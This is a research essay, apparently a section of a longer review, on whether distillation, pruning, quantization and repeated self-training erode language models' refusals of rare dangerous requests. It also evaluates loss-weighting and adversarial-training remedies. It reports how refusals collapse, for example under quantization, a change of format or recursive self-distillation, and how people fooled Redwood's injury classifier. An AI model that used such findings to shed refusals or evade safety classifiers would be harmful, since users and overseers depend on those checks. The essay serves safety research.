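Some pruning makes models safer. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that removing 3 per cent of weights uniformly from a model without safety training modestly reduced unsafe output. But it also cut the usefulness score from 8.07 to 2.70, and a model that writes badly presumably also writes bad instructions for causing harm. Repeatedly removing weights linked to unsafe output worked much better. According to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing weights tied to harmful output made models with safety training refuse more often and those without it refuse less.

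### Too little room, or nothing to keep refusals in place?

A student can lose its refusals during distillation even when it has enough capacity to keep them along with its other skills. Training on harmless data can overwrite the refusals by changing weights they depend on, and nothing in the loss counteracts the change.

Overwriting explains the experiments on harmless data more easily than a capacity shortage does. The students were already aligned, and the data lacked the dangerous requests that would have kept their refusals in place. A capacity shortage also would not easily explain why the same student, on the same instructions, lost many more refusals in one text format than in another.

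Falling short of its teacher isn't by itself a sign that a student has too little capacity, because students at least as large as their teachers can fall short too. The weak copying that Mason-Williams and colleagues found occurred even in students with the same architecture and starting weights as their teachers, which had enough capacity for an exact copy. In some experiments, larger students copied more of the teacher's mistakes. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 23 points of reasoning performance after training on safety data from a 1.5-billion-parameter model of another family.

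Limited capacity could still be a second cause, and it might matter more as students get smaller. To test this, researchers need to vary the student's size while holding the data fixed.

### What happens when only the size changes?

We found no study that distils one teacher into students of several sizes, with the same data and the same initial refusals, and then compares how often the students refuse, though several come close.

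Zhang and colleagues added three larger students to their experiment. After training on the same teacher's replies, harmful compliance rose by 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 6.8 points in a 12-billion Gemma 3, and 0.9 points in a 14-billion Qwen3. The Llama and Gemma models are from different generations than the smaller ones, so those comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. The two Qwen3 models are a better comparison. Harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points in the smaller one, about three times as much as in the larger one. That agrees with the capacity prediction, but it is one pair of models and a difference of less than two points. Size explains little across the families, since the 13-billion Llama 2 got much worse while the 8-billion Llama 3 hardly changed.

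The gap is larger in Kadadekar's results. AWQ and GPTQ cut refusals by 62 and 68 points in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, by 23 and 21 points in the 3-billion version, and by 16 and 12 points in the 7-billion Mistral. If refusals are usually more robust in larger models, a small student may start distillation with refusals that are easier to damage. But quantization involves no further training, so these figures don't show that refusals are dropped because behaviours compete for capacity.

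The models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 come closest to a natural experiment. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained Qwen students of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 samples selected with R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 had a training stage devoted to safety, but that none is documented for the students. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested the safety of these four students and two Llama students.

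Even here, the two smaller Qwen students began as models specialised in mathematics and the two larger ones as general chat models, so their refusal behaviour may have differed before distillation. A fair comparison would stay within each pair and measure each student's change from its own starting model.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used several teachers to train students of various sizes to reason about safety before answering. The safety gap between teacher and student was not directly proportional to model size or capability, and the choice of teacher made a difference. This counts against the idea that smaller students are always less safe, but differences between teachers could be masking an effect of capacity.

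Size matters even when a student is trained only to recognise harm. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) distilled large models into small classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. On deliberately difficult examples, a 66-million-parameter student scored 0.62, about the same as the smaller of its two teachers, while a student of about 4 million parameters scored 0.48. The smallest student also raised false alarms on 20 per cent of harmless prompts, twice the rate of the larger one. The two students have different architectures. Neither had to learn any other task, so the result shows that a network can be too small to recognise harm well, but not whether it loses that ability when other skills use the capacity.

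### Benchmark requests are not rare requests

The requests in these benchmarks are mostly plainly harmful and belong to familiar types such as weapons, theft, malware and hate speech. Developers presumably train their chat models on many examples of refusing these types. The capacity argument is about much rarer cases, such as an unusual danger that nobody has written a test for, or a dangerous request that looks ordinary.

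So high benchmark scores are weak evidence that a student will handle rare dangers safely. It may refuse a plain request for a weapon because it recognises a few words, and fail when the danger takes several steps to notice. Falling scores also aren't good evidence that rare features are lost first, because refusing the benchmark requests was never a rare behaviour. When the transfer set contains only harmless tasks, common and rare dangers both have a loss weight of zero. Which refusals survive then depends on how strongly the student had learned them before distillation and how much they overlap with ordinary skills. Refusals of rare dangers are probably weaker before distillation, but none of these studies measures refusals of both common and rare dangers.

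The tests are also too small to measure high reliability. A student that refused all 100 unsafe prompts in the pruning study could still fail on up to 3 per cent of similar requests, at 95 per cent confidence.

### A test that separates capacity from missing data

The earlier proposal to train language models on invented facts can be adapted to refusals. Researchers could invent a substance, train a teacher to refuse any question about how to make it, and confirm that the teacher still answers questions about real, harmless substances. Since the substance doesn't exist, the questions would be safe to use, and no student would have been trained on them before.

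The students should come from one family of models trained on the same text, in at least three sizes, with the largest as big as the teacher. Before distillation, the researchers would train every student to refuse these questions equally often. Then they would distil all of them on the same prompts in the same format, varying only how many prompts concern the invented substance.

| Comparison | If capacity is short | If the data are missing |
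|---|---|---|
| Students of all sizes, no prompts about the substance | Smaller students lose more refusals, and the largest keeps nearly all | Students of every size lose refusals |
| The same students, with a few hundred such prompts added | Refusals return in larger students but not in the smallest | Refusals return at every size |
| The same few hundred prompts, mixed with many more kinds of ordinary task | The smallest students lose refusals again | Refusals stay |

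The last comparison is the most informative because it holds the number of dangerous examples fixed while the demand for capacity grows. As in any test of capacity, training must continue until the loss on the rare cases levels off. The first comparison also needs a check with unrelated harmful requests, because the student models may forget the new refusals faster than long-established ones.

The pruning study ran part of the second comparison, using one size of Qwen and ordinary harmful requests. Refusals returned when the training data included them, which favours missing data as the explanation for lost refusals on common dangers. Nobody seems to have run any of the three comparisons for rare dangers in much smaller student models.

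## Can changing the loss or the data keep rare behaviours in?

Developers choose both the loss function and the transfer set, so they can give a rare behaviour more loss weight. In the earlier worked example, a refusal needed on one prompt in a million had an eleventh of the loss weight of formatting bibliographies. If a developer multiplies the loss on those dangerous prompts by 12, or puts 12 times as many of them into the transfer set, the refusal clears the cut-off and the student drops the bibliography skill instead. With a weight $w_k$ for each type of input, the loss becomes

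$$L = \sum_k w_k f_k D_k$$

and on paper it makes no difference whether the factor of 12 multiplies the frequency or the divergence.

### What the weight displaces

Keeping one refusal raises the unweighted average loss by about 0.000046 nats per prompt, which no ordinary test would detect, and makes a million bibliographies a day slightly worse. The increase in loss grows with the number of dangers on the developer's list. If there are a thousand, and each needs capacity of its own, the student loses roughly a thousand ordinary skills. The least valuable go first, so each further skill lost raises the loss by more than the one before.

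A weight also makes the student quicker to refuse. Take the blurred danger detector from the discussion of superposition, in a layer 1,000 dimensions wide, where a dangerous request gives a signal of 1, an ordinary one gives 0, and interference adds noise with variance σ² = 0.067. If a share *p* of requests is dangerous and a miss counts *w* times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold for refusing is

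$$\theta = \frac{1}{2} + \sigma^2 \ln\frac{1-p}{w\,p}$$

For one dangerous request in a million, this gives:

| Weight on dangerous requests | Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Ordinary requests refused per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 5% | 0.02 |
| 11 | 1.26 | 16% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 56% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 97% | 26,000 |

So with a weight just large enough to keep the feature, the student still misses five in six dangerous requests. A larger weight makes it miss fewer but refuse needlessly more often. It can improve on both only if the feature gets more capacity, which reduces interference. Weighting also favours giving the feature more capacity, because it raises the feature's marginal value, but the table leaves out this effect.

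### Weighting against adding examples

Weighting rare requests more heavily in the loss and adding more examples of them work differently in practice. A weight does nothing for a type of request that the transfer set lacks. Even if the set is large enough to contain a one-in-a-million request, training uses small batches, so the request appears rarely, and a heavy weight then produces one very large update. Engineers commonly cap the size of each update, which cancels much of the weight. Extra examples spread the same total weight over many steps.

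New examples also add information that a higher loss weight on existing examples does not. A student can memorise ten copies of one dangerous request without learning what makes it dangerous, but this is harder with ten different requests. Distillation suits this approach because the developer only has to write the prompts and the teacher supplies the targets.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that changing the data and weighting the loss had different effects on networks trained to tell cats from dogs in pictures. When they removed some of the images of one animal, the networks labelled too many test images as the other. Reducing the loss on the more numerous animal by the same factor should have restored the balance, but it did not. Removing images also removes information, so the experiment doesn't show that repeating images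 would have worked where weights failed.

### Weights fade when a network can fit everything

Byrd and Lipton's main result is more worrying for anyone who relies on weights, because the weights' effect faded with long training. They gave one animal up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation between the weights and the predictions. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, close to the 78 per cent for runs that differed only in their random initialisation. The 82 per cent is slightly inflated because each weighted model's prediction was a majority vote over nine runs. BERT, a language model, behaved similarly when trained to spot paraphrases, though its predictions took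 more than 100 passes to settle and engineers usually stop after three or four.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a margin *m*, the loss on it is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as moving the example 5.5 units closer to the boundary. A network that already gets every training example right can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, and as the margins grow, those 5.5 units matter less. For linear networks on data that a straight boundary can separate, theorists have proved that the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples, whatever the weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the fading that Byrd and Lipton observed.

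A penalty on large weights restored some of the effect of weighting examples, probably because it stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found needing the penalty awkward, since the strength of the weighting then depends on a setting unrelated to how much anyone cares about the examples.

When a student is distilled on the teacher's full probabilities, it has finite target scores, so its own scores don't grow without limit. But if it matches the teacher on every prompt in the transfer set, every divergence is zero, so the loss is zero however the prompts are weighted.

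### Why a small student is a better case

Weighting examples in the loss matters when a model has to make errors somewhere. Byrd and Lipton give the example of fitting a straight line to points on a curve, where heavier weights on some points pull the line towards them. A student too small for its task also has to make errors, so weighting should work best in the case the capacity argument describes.

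However, whether a student is too small depends on its transfer set. A model with a billion parameters is far too small to learn everything its teacher has learned, but it may still be large enough to memorise 15,000 instructions. If it is, the effect of loss weights will fade with long training, and the student's response to new dangerous requests will depend on how well it generalises. A developer can check whether this is the case by training without loss weights and then measuring the loss on the dangerous prompts in the transfer set. If the loss is near zero, heavier weights won't help, but more varied prompts might. If it is high, the student lacks either capacity or training steps, and a weight can help with both.

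### Training on the worst group

A developer who doesn't know how large the weights should be can have training set them. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the training data into groups and minimised the loss on whichever group was doing worst:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g}\big[\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss on input *x*. The formula does not depend on frequency, so a type of request that makes up a millionth of the data counts as much as one that makes up half. In practice, the algorithm keeps a running weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and uses these weights to update the network.

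In Waterbirds, one of the datasets Sagawa and colleagues used, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, and a network that judges by the background gets these wrong. In CelebA, another of the datasets, the task is to identify hair colour, and blond men make up 0.9 per cent of the training images. The team trained networks of the same size with either an ordinary penalty on large weights or one 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong. The stronger penalty prevented the networks from fitting every training image.

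| Penalty on weights | Loss | Waterbirds: average test accuracy | Waterbirds: worst group, training | Waterbirds: worst group, test | CelebA: average test accuracy | CelebA: worst group, training | CelebA: worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary | Worst-group | 97.4% | 100% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 100% | 41.1% |
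| Strong | Average | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Strong | Worst-group | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With the ordinary penalty, the networks fitted nearly every training image. Switching to the worst-group loss then did not help the worst group in CelebA, consistent with Byrd and Lipton's result, but in Waterbirds it raised that group's test accuracy from 60 to 77 per cent. With the strong penalty and the average loss, the networks misclassified most of the worst group, even on training images, while average accuracy hardly changed. This is the pattern expected from the capacity argument, observed in real networks. With the same strong penalty, the worst-group loss restored accuracy on that group, lowering average accuracy by about two points in CelebA and not at all in Waterbirds.

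A strong penalty is only a proxy for a small network, and one image in 86 is far more common than one request in a million. The smaller the group, the more easily a network can fit its examples without learning anything general. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network trained on the worst-group loss, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15 points for the smallest group and by 1 point for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group. This raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy to 93.7 per cent. When they made the term too large, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

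### When no fixed weight works

Sagawa and colleagues also compared their method of training on the worst-group loss with sampling every group equally often, which amounts to a fixed weight for each. Equal sampling did nearly as well on images, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent against 91.4 on Waterbirds and 83.3 against 88.9 on CelebA. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it reached only 64.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 for training on the average loss and 77.7 for the worst-group loss. Equal sampling seems to have overemphasised the rare group and damaged performance on the others.

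They proved that suitable fixed weights always exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, and gave an example in which none exist. The same is true of the earlier case of two features with increasing returns to capacity, where no suitable weights exist. In that case, missing a feature gives a loss of 1, and a share *c* of the one dimension reduces that loss by $c^2$. Whatever the weights, the weighted total is lowest when one feature takes the whole dimension, which leaves the other with a loss of 1. Splitting the dimension equally gives each feature a loss of 0.75. This split minimises the worst-group loss, but no choice of weights produces it. Weights can determine which of two behaviours a student drops, while a student trained on the worst-group loss may keep half of each.

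A half-learned refusal behaviour may be of little use. The worst-group loss also doesn't take stakes into account. If olympiad mathematics has the highest loss, training devotes the student's capacity to it, even though a small student will never master it. The developer has to define the groups and decide which ones should get this protection.

### Tilted loss

Tilted loss needs no groups. Tian Li, Ahmad Beirami and colleagues described it in *Tilted empirical risk minimization* (2020):

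$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln \mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{t\,\ell(x)}\big]$$

When *t* is close to zero, this loss is roughly the ordinary average loss, and as *t* grows it approaches the loss on the single worst input. In between, each input is weighted in proportion to $e^{t\ell(x)}$, so the inputs the student handles worst get the most weight.

In the worked example, with *t* = 1 and a student that otherwise matches its teacher, losing the refusal adds 0.000089 to the tilted loss and losing the bibliography skill adds 0.000051. Keeping the refusal now reduces the loss more than keeping the bibliography skill, even though nobody has labelled any requests as dangerous. Tilting multiplies the penalty for losing the refusal entirely by about 20. But a refusal that works half the time adds only 0.64 nats per request, and tilting multiplies that penalty by just 1.4, so the tilted loss is better at preventing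 a behaviour from disappearing than at making it highly reliable.

It also doesn't distinguish dangerous requests from other inputs that the student handles badly. A one-in-a-million question about medieval coinage with a loss of 4.5 nats gets the same boost as the refusal, and many more rare inputs are harmless than dangerous. In ordinary training, wrongly labelled examples get the boost as well. A student distilled from full probabilities mostly avoids the labelling problem, since its targets are the teacher's probabilities.

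The same idea may be useful for sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's hidden states as combinations of a few features from a long list. They learn by reducing average reconstruction error with a limited list, so a rare concept may get no entry, much as a small student may drop a rare feature. A sparse autoencoder used to check whether a student has kept a rare danger feature could therefore miss it even if the student has it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which develops specialised sparse autoencoders for rare concepts, cites tilted loss.

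### Training on failures that people find

The methods above require a supply of dangerous inputs. Adversarial training creates that supply by searching for inputs on which the model fails and adding them to the training data. Redwood Research's 2022 project on filtering injuries out of stories, mentioned at the start, was an early attempt to reach very high reliability this way.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier of about 300 million parameters then estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury. The researchers showed the classifier examples of injury up to five times as often as they occurred in its data. They also rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2 per cent estimated chance of injury, and the model proposed new sentences until one passed. The classifier rejected about a quarter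 of harmless sentences, yet human raters liked the filtered stories nearly as much as the unfiltered ones.

Most of the reduction in injuries came from that threshold. Without a filter, 2.4 per cent of sentences introduced an injury, compared with about 0.003 per cent with the original classifier. Ziegler and colleagues then hired people to write examples that fooled the classifier, had GPT-3 paraphrase those examples, and gave the writers a tool that suggested which words to change. They replaced about 19,000 of the 166,210 training examples with the results. The failure rate afterwards was 0.002 per cent, which is indistinguishable from 0.003 because each estimate rested on two missed injuries among 2,447.

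The difference was larger for attackers. Ziegler and colleagues report that the average time needed to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 to 44 without it. The remaining failures were less blatant on average.

In the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Training on attacks had not measurably improved reliability on ordinary stories, and he thought other kinds of attack would probably still work. The team later wrote that its original announcement had been too positive. One member took about 40 minutes to find a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.1 per cent. At an ordinary threshold of 50 per cent, the classifier judged more than 99 per cent of the held-out tool-assisted examples harmless,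 though most described injuries.

The team blamed small models and too few examples, about 6,000 from human writers, but did not test whether capacity or data mattered more. It also suspected that some of the gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

A story generator can replace a rejected sentence by drawing another, but the severe threshold wouldn't suit a chatbot, because refusing a quarter of ordinary requests would drive users away.

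### Two teachers, one student

Recent work gets its dangerous inputs from existing collections and uses distillation to supply the answers. The method that Guo and colleagues devised for repairing models that an attacker has fine-tuned, mentioned earlier, has two teachers: the original safe model for harmful prompts and the fine-tuned one for ordinary tasks. A label on each training prompt decides which of them the student has to match. For each token the loss is

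$$\ell = \sum_{v \in K} q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} + \bar q\,\ln\frac{\bar q}{\bar p}$$

where *q* and *p* are the teacher's and student's probabilities, *K* holds the teacher's 50 likeliest tokens, and $\bar q$ and $\bar p$ are the probabilities left over for all the others. Choosing the teacher's likeliest tokens, instead of the student's, keeps a refusal in the sum even when the student has almost lost it.

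In one test, an attacked Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters that had learned to write database queries complied with 62 per cent of harmful requests. After training on 1,250 ordinary examples and 250 harmful prompts, it complied with 2.4 per cent and wrote queries as well as before. It complied with 9.3 per cent after training on a larger set and 1.8 per cent after training on a still larger one, so a difference of a few points between runs means little. In a related experiment, leaving out the task teacher barely changed safety but lowered query accuracy from 0.61 to 0.56.

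The repaired model was about as safe as its safety teacher. The original model complied with 1.7 per cent of harmful requests in the standard chat format and 18.6 per cent in plain text, while the repaired model complied with 2.4 and 19.7 per cent. An attacker who can change the format can therefore recover much of the harmful behaviour in either model.

Routing determines what the student copies, but how much the refusals count in the loss depends on the training mixture. Harmful prompts made up a sixth of the examples, about 170,000 times the frequency of a one-in-a-million request. The student was the same size as its teachers, so the experiment doesn't show that a smaller one could keep both skills. The pruned Qwen described earlier is closer to that case, and it regained its refusals from a similar share of safety examples. However, both studies used familiar kinds of danger.

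### Dangers that nobody has listed

Every method so far except tilted loss requires somebody to supply the dangerous inputs or name the groups, and tilted loss can only reweight inputs that the data contain. Searching for failures can uncover more dangerous inputs, but with diminishing returns. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the *N*th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a second year about one more, while a system used by millions of people keeps encountering new situations.

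Developers can't read the missing frequencies off a clean test record either. Suppose that a student has handled *n* prompts without a catastrophe, and that beforehand every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next *m* prompts is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After a million prompts without a failure, this gives a 50 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next million and a 99.9 per cent chance in the next billion. A more optimistic starting assumption would lower these figures, but it would need justification.

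The ideal weight for a danger depends on how often it comes up in use and how much harm a miss would do. For catastrophes, a developer may not know either within a factor of a hundred. Guessing too high is usually the less harmful mistake. In the detector table, raising the weight from 11 to 1,000 adds about 100 needless refusals per million prompts, whereas guessing too low can cause the network to drop the refusal.

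Giving extra weight to known dangers might also protect against unknown ones if they share features. For example, extra weight on refusing requests about explosives and poisons could strengthen a general feature that detects possible harm to people, which an unforeseen dangerous request would also activate. The Redwood results give this some support, because classifiers trained on the earlier kinds of attack were also more robust to the tool-assisted one, though the results suggest that the protection is partial.

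Christiano has argued that checking for a property need not add much computation to training if the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that some model close to any given model already has it, and the main task takes nearly all of the model's capacity. The same reasoning applies to capacity in a small student, and it supports his guess, mentioned at the start, that a crude rule against catastrophe may take little capacity. Such a rule needs wide margins, which a student could maintain if it could pass doubtful requests to a larger model.

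The Redwood filter shows that a property can look simpler than it is. The phrase "introduces an injury" is short, but one of the researchers remarked that the classifier had to understand thousands of ways an injury could occur. A student that already has a general concept of harm, because ordinary questions need it, could satisfy Christiano's rule with little extra capacity. If it had to learn each kind of harm separately, it would need far more capacity, as well as examples of kinds that nobody has thought of.

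## What happens when distillation is repeated?

In iterated amplification, each round's teacher is a person working with many copies of the previous round's student. If the student stops refusing a dangerous request in one round, the next teacher will refuse it only if the person and the copies can work out together that it is dangerous.

### Voting among copies

Even small error rates grow in such a scheme. Suppose H's answer depends on ten copies of X, each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and one wrong contribution spoils the answer. H's answer is then wrong 9.6 per cent of the time. If the next X learns to be wrong that often and H again combines ten copies, the figure rises to 63 per cent, and after a third round almost every answer is wrong.

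In 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy he called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an answer, and each then says which proposals it approves of. The system uses the proposal with the most approval. If one copy has gone wrong, its bad proposal loses as long as the other two can recognise a good answer.

The simplest version is a majority vote. If each copy fails independently with probability *p*, the vote fails when two or three copies do:

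$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A majority vote among three copies cuts an error rate of 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. If a panel of three replaces each of H's ten copies, the answer is bad 0.3 per cent of the time after one round and 0.03 per cent after two, so reliability now improves with each round. It improves only if the error rate starts below about 3.5 per cent. From 5 per cent, the error rate rises to 7, 13, 39 and then 98 per cent over four rounds.

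Christiano also required that the good copies be able to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't recognise each other's good answers, voting can't get the error below 1 per cent. A bad copy must not be much cleverer than the others, or it will persuade them. Discussion also leaves each copy less time to think about the question.

### Failures that every copy shares

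Copies of a network can easily agree when the choice is between refusing and complying, but independent errors are harder to get because the copies share the same gaps. Suppose that X complies with 1 per cent of dangerous requests. If it has a 1 per cent chance of complying with each one, a majority vote of three copies cuts the failures to 0.03 per cent. But a dropped feature makes the network fail consistently on a particular kind of request. If X always complies with a rare kind that makes up 1 per cent of the total, the vote changes nothing.

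The error rate that matters is therefore the rate on one particular request:

| Chance that one copy complies with a dangerous request | Majority of three complies | All three comply |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A majority vote over X's answers reduces failures on requests that X usually gets right and increases them on requests that X usually gets wrong. So if a refusal has become rare, voting makes it even rarer, and the next student learns from the voted answers.

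The last column shows a stricter rule, under which the system refuses if any copy does. With enough copies, this rule can recover a blurred feature. Suppose each copy independently refuses 10 per cent of some kind of dangerous request and 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests. A panel of 44 copies then refuses 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and about 4 per cent of the ordinary ones. If the feature is gone, each copy refuses both kinds equally often, so a panel of any size does too.

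### Rebuilding the behaviour from common skills

Splitting a question into parts can sometimes give the amplified system an ability that no copy of X has, which a vote among the copies can't do. Suppose X no longer recognises a dangerous combination of two cleaning products, because people rarely ask about it. A user wants to mix them into a stronger bathroom cleaner. If H passes the request on directly, every copy explains how. H might instead ask what each product contains, what those substances produce when mixed, and whether the result is safe to breathe. X can answer each subquestion with the chemistry and medicine it uses for common questions. H then combines the answers and warns the user.

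The next student trains on that warning, but the warning is still as rare as before. A student of the same size, trained on the same mixture of requests, is therefore no more likely to keep it than the last one was. The amplified system can rebuild the behaviour in every round, but the fast model, which is the one people will use, loses it each time.

H can give X's general sense of harm more weight in the loss by asking, for every request, whether somebody could get hurt. But this does almost nothing for dangers that don't resemble any common one.

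Splitting fails when H has no reason to ask about the danger. If H responds to the request for a cleaner by asking only which proportions remove limescale best, none of the answers will mention fumes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that in this kind of scheme the amplified model has an incentive to avoid questions that are likely to make its copies fail. That helps only if the model can tell which questions those are, and a missing feature gives no sign that it is missing. Later rounds may also be worse than early ones, because H hands X larger subquestions as X improves. X then answers in one step what H used to break into parts, and misses any danger that only the parts reveal.

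Christiano treated inputs on which a system nearly always fails as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. He hoped to solve it by breaking up each input so that no single copy of the system has to react to the whole. But he wrote that this, combined with distillation, removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Weaknesses from the learning process, or from limits on what the model can represent, need some other solution. These include features lost because the network lacks capacity.

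### Hazard discrimination over generations

Du, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation*, offer a mathematical model of what repeated distillation does to refusals. They sort inputs into ordinary and hazardous ones, and replies into answers and refusals. Reliability, *R*, is the chance that the model answers an ordinary input, and safety, *S*, is the chance that it refuses a hazardous one. One number ties them together:

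$$\operatorname{logit} R + \operatorname{logit} S = K, \qquad \operatorname{logit} u = \ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

*K* is the hazard discrimination capability. At *K* = 0, the model refuses hazardous and ordinary inputs equally often. Changing the model's general tendency to refuse trades *R* against *S* without changing *K*.

At *K* = 3.47, for example, a model can be right 85 per cent of the time on both ordinary and hazardous requests. If it may refuse only one ordinary request in 100, it refuses 25 per cent of hazardous ones, and if only one in 1,000, it refuses 3 per cent.

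In repeated distillation, each student becomes the next teacher. When the student follows its teacher only weakly, *K* changes from generation *l* to the next as

$$K_{l+1} \approx (1-a)\,K_l + 4\gamma\,(R_l + S_l - 1)$$

Here *a* is the share of the teacher's discrimination that a smaller student lacks before it learns from the teacher, and γ is how strongly the student then follows the teacher. The γ term, which represents the teacher's reinforcement, shrinks to zero as *K* approaches zero, because a teacher that can't tell hazards apart can't teach the student to do so.

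The outcome depends on the ratio *a*/γ and on how the student leans before distillation. Take a student so eager to help that, with no ability to discriminate, it would answer 95 per cent of all requests. The equations then give three regimes:

- **Always lost** (*a*/γ above about 0.37). Shrinking removes discrimination faster than any teacher restores it, and the line of students ends up refusing 5 per cent of hazardous requests, the same share as of ordinary ones.
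- **Always kept** (*a*/γ below about 0.19). Even a slight ability to discriminate grows over the generations until it settles at a stable level.
- **Kept only if the first teacher is strong enough** (between the two). At a ratio of 0.3, if the first teacher has the same leaning and refuses more than about 36 per cent of hazardous requests, its descendants climb towards 97 per cent. If it refuses fewer, they sink to 5.

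The middle range exists only when the undistilled student either answers or refuses more than about 79 per cent of requests. Chat models answer nearly all requests, so if the theoretical model is right, the quality of the first teacher may matter a great deal for them.

### What the model leaves out

Any *R* and *S* give some value of *K*, so the testable claim is that *K* stays constant when only the threshold for refusing moves. Du and colleagues tested this on twelve points read off a graph of another group's published measurements of one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Safety ranged from 71 to 98 per cent and reliability from 37 to 92 per cent, while *K* stayed between 3.2 and 3.8, with a mean of 3.47 and a standard deviation of 0.16. For a version of the model also trained on answerable requests included for contrast, the mean was 4.47 and the standard deviation 0.45. *K* was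 3.3 at one end of that version's curve, up to 4.9 in the middle and 4.1 at the other end, so it is only roughly constant.

These measurements did not involve distillation, so the three regimes, and the prediction that *K* settles at a fixed value instead of rising or falling for ever, remain untested.

The model also has no term for how rare hazards are. It uses the same γ for both kinds of input, as if the teacher corrected the student equally strongly on each. If hazards made up one request in a million, the student would get almost no correction on them.

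The treatment of network size is also crude. In an example network, Du and colleagues derive *a* from the share of hidden units removed, *s*, as $1-(1-s)^{1-p}$, where *p* (below 1) describes how quickly the units' contributions to discrimination fall with rank. With *p* = 0.5, removing half the hidden units loses 29 per cent of *K*. Keeping any discrimination requires a γ of about 0.29 or more, but the equations assume that γ is far below 1. They therefore suit many small reductions better than a single reduction to a student a tenth of the size.

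When the student is as large as its teacher, *a* is zero, and under the formula *K* rises every generation without limit. That can't be right in general, and in experiments at constant size, refusals can collapse instead.

### Repeated training at constant size

In self-distillation, a model learns to reproduce the answers it would give with extra text in its prompt, and the updated model then becomes its own teacher. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tested this using a short, harmless cue as the extra text. The models at first refused, or answered safely, all 20 harmful requests in the training set. On a separate benchmark of harmful requests, compliance rose from 31 to 97 per cent in Qwen3 and from 26 to 94 per cent in Phi-4, both 14-billion-parameter models. Scores on mathematics and on following instructions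 held up.

Capacity can't explain this, since the models never shrank. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of the opening words and that repetition amplifies the shift. The models had changed most in the first few tokens of their answers, where a refusal usually begins. Compliance did not rise when the cue was an instruction not to help, or, in early trials, when the models were trained on randomly generated harmless requests. The figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers reported each model at the stage of training where it scored as most harmful. Each "round" was also a single small update, so one round of amplification might contain thousands of them.

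Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much more stability. They gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers, then another on that copy's answers, and so on. The trait usually persisted or faded. With enough examples per cycle, one trait lasted at least 20 cycles. In the tests with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait. Amplification became common when the researchers used preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, and let each generation continue from its predecessor's weights. The amplification mostly vanished when every generation restarted from the original model.

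This suggests that starting each round from a trusted model, and passing on only the data, limits drift. But these traits affected answers to open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions, so they appeared in much of the training data. A refusal needed once in a million requests would be missing from nearly every round's data. Even a trait that appeared throughout the data often faded when Roe and colleagues used few examples.

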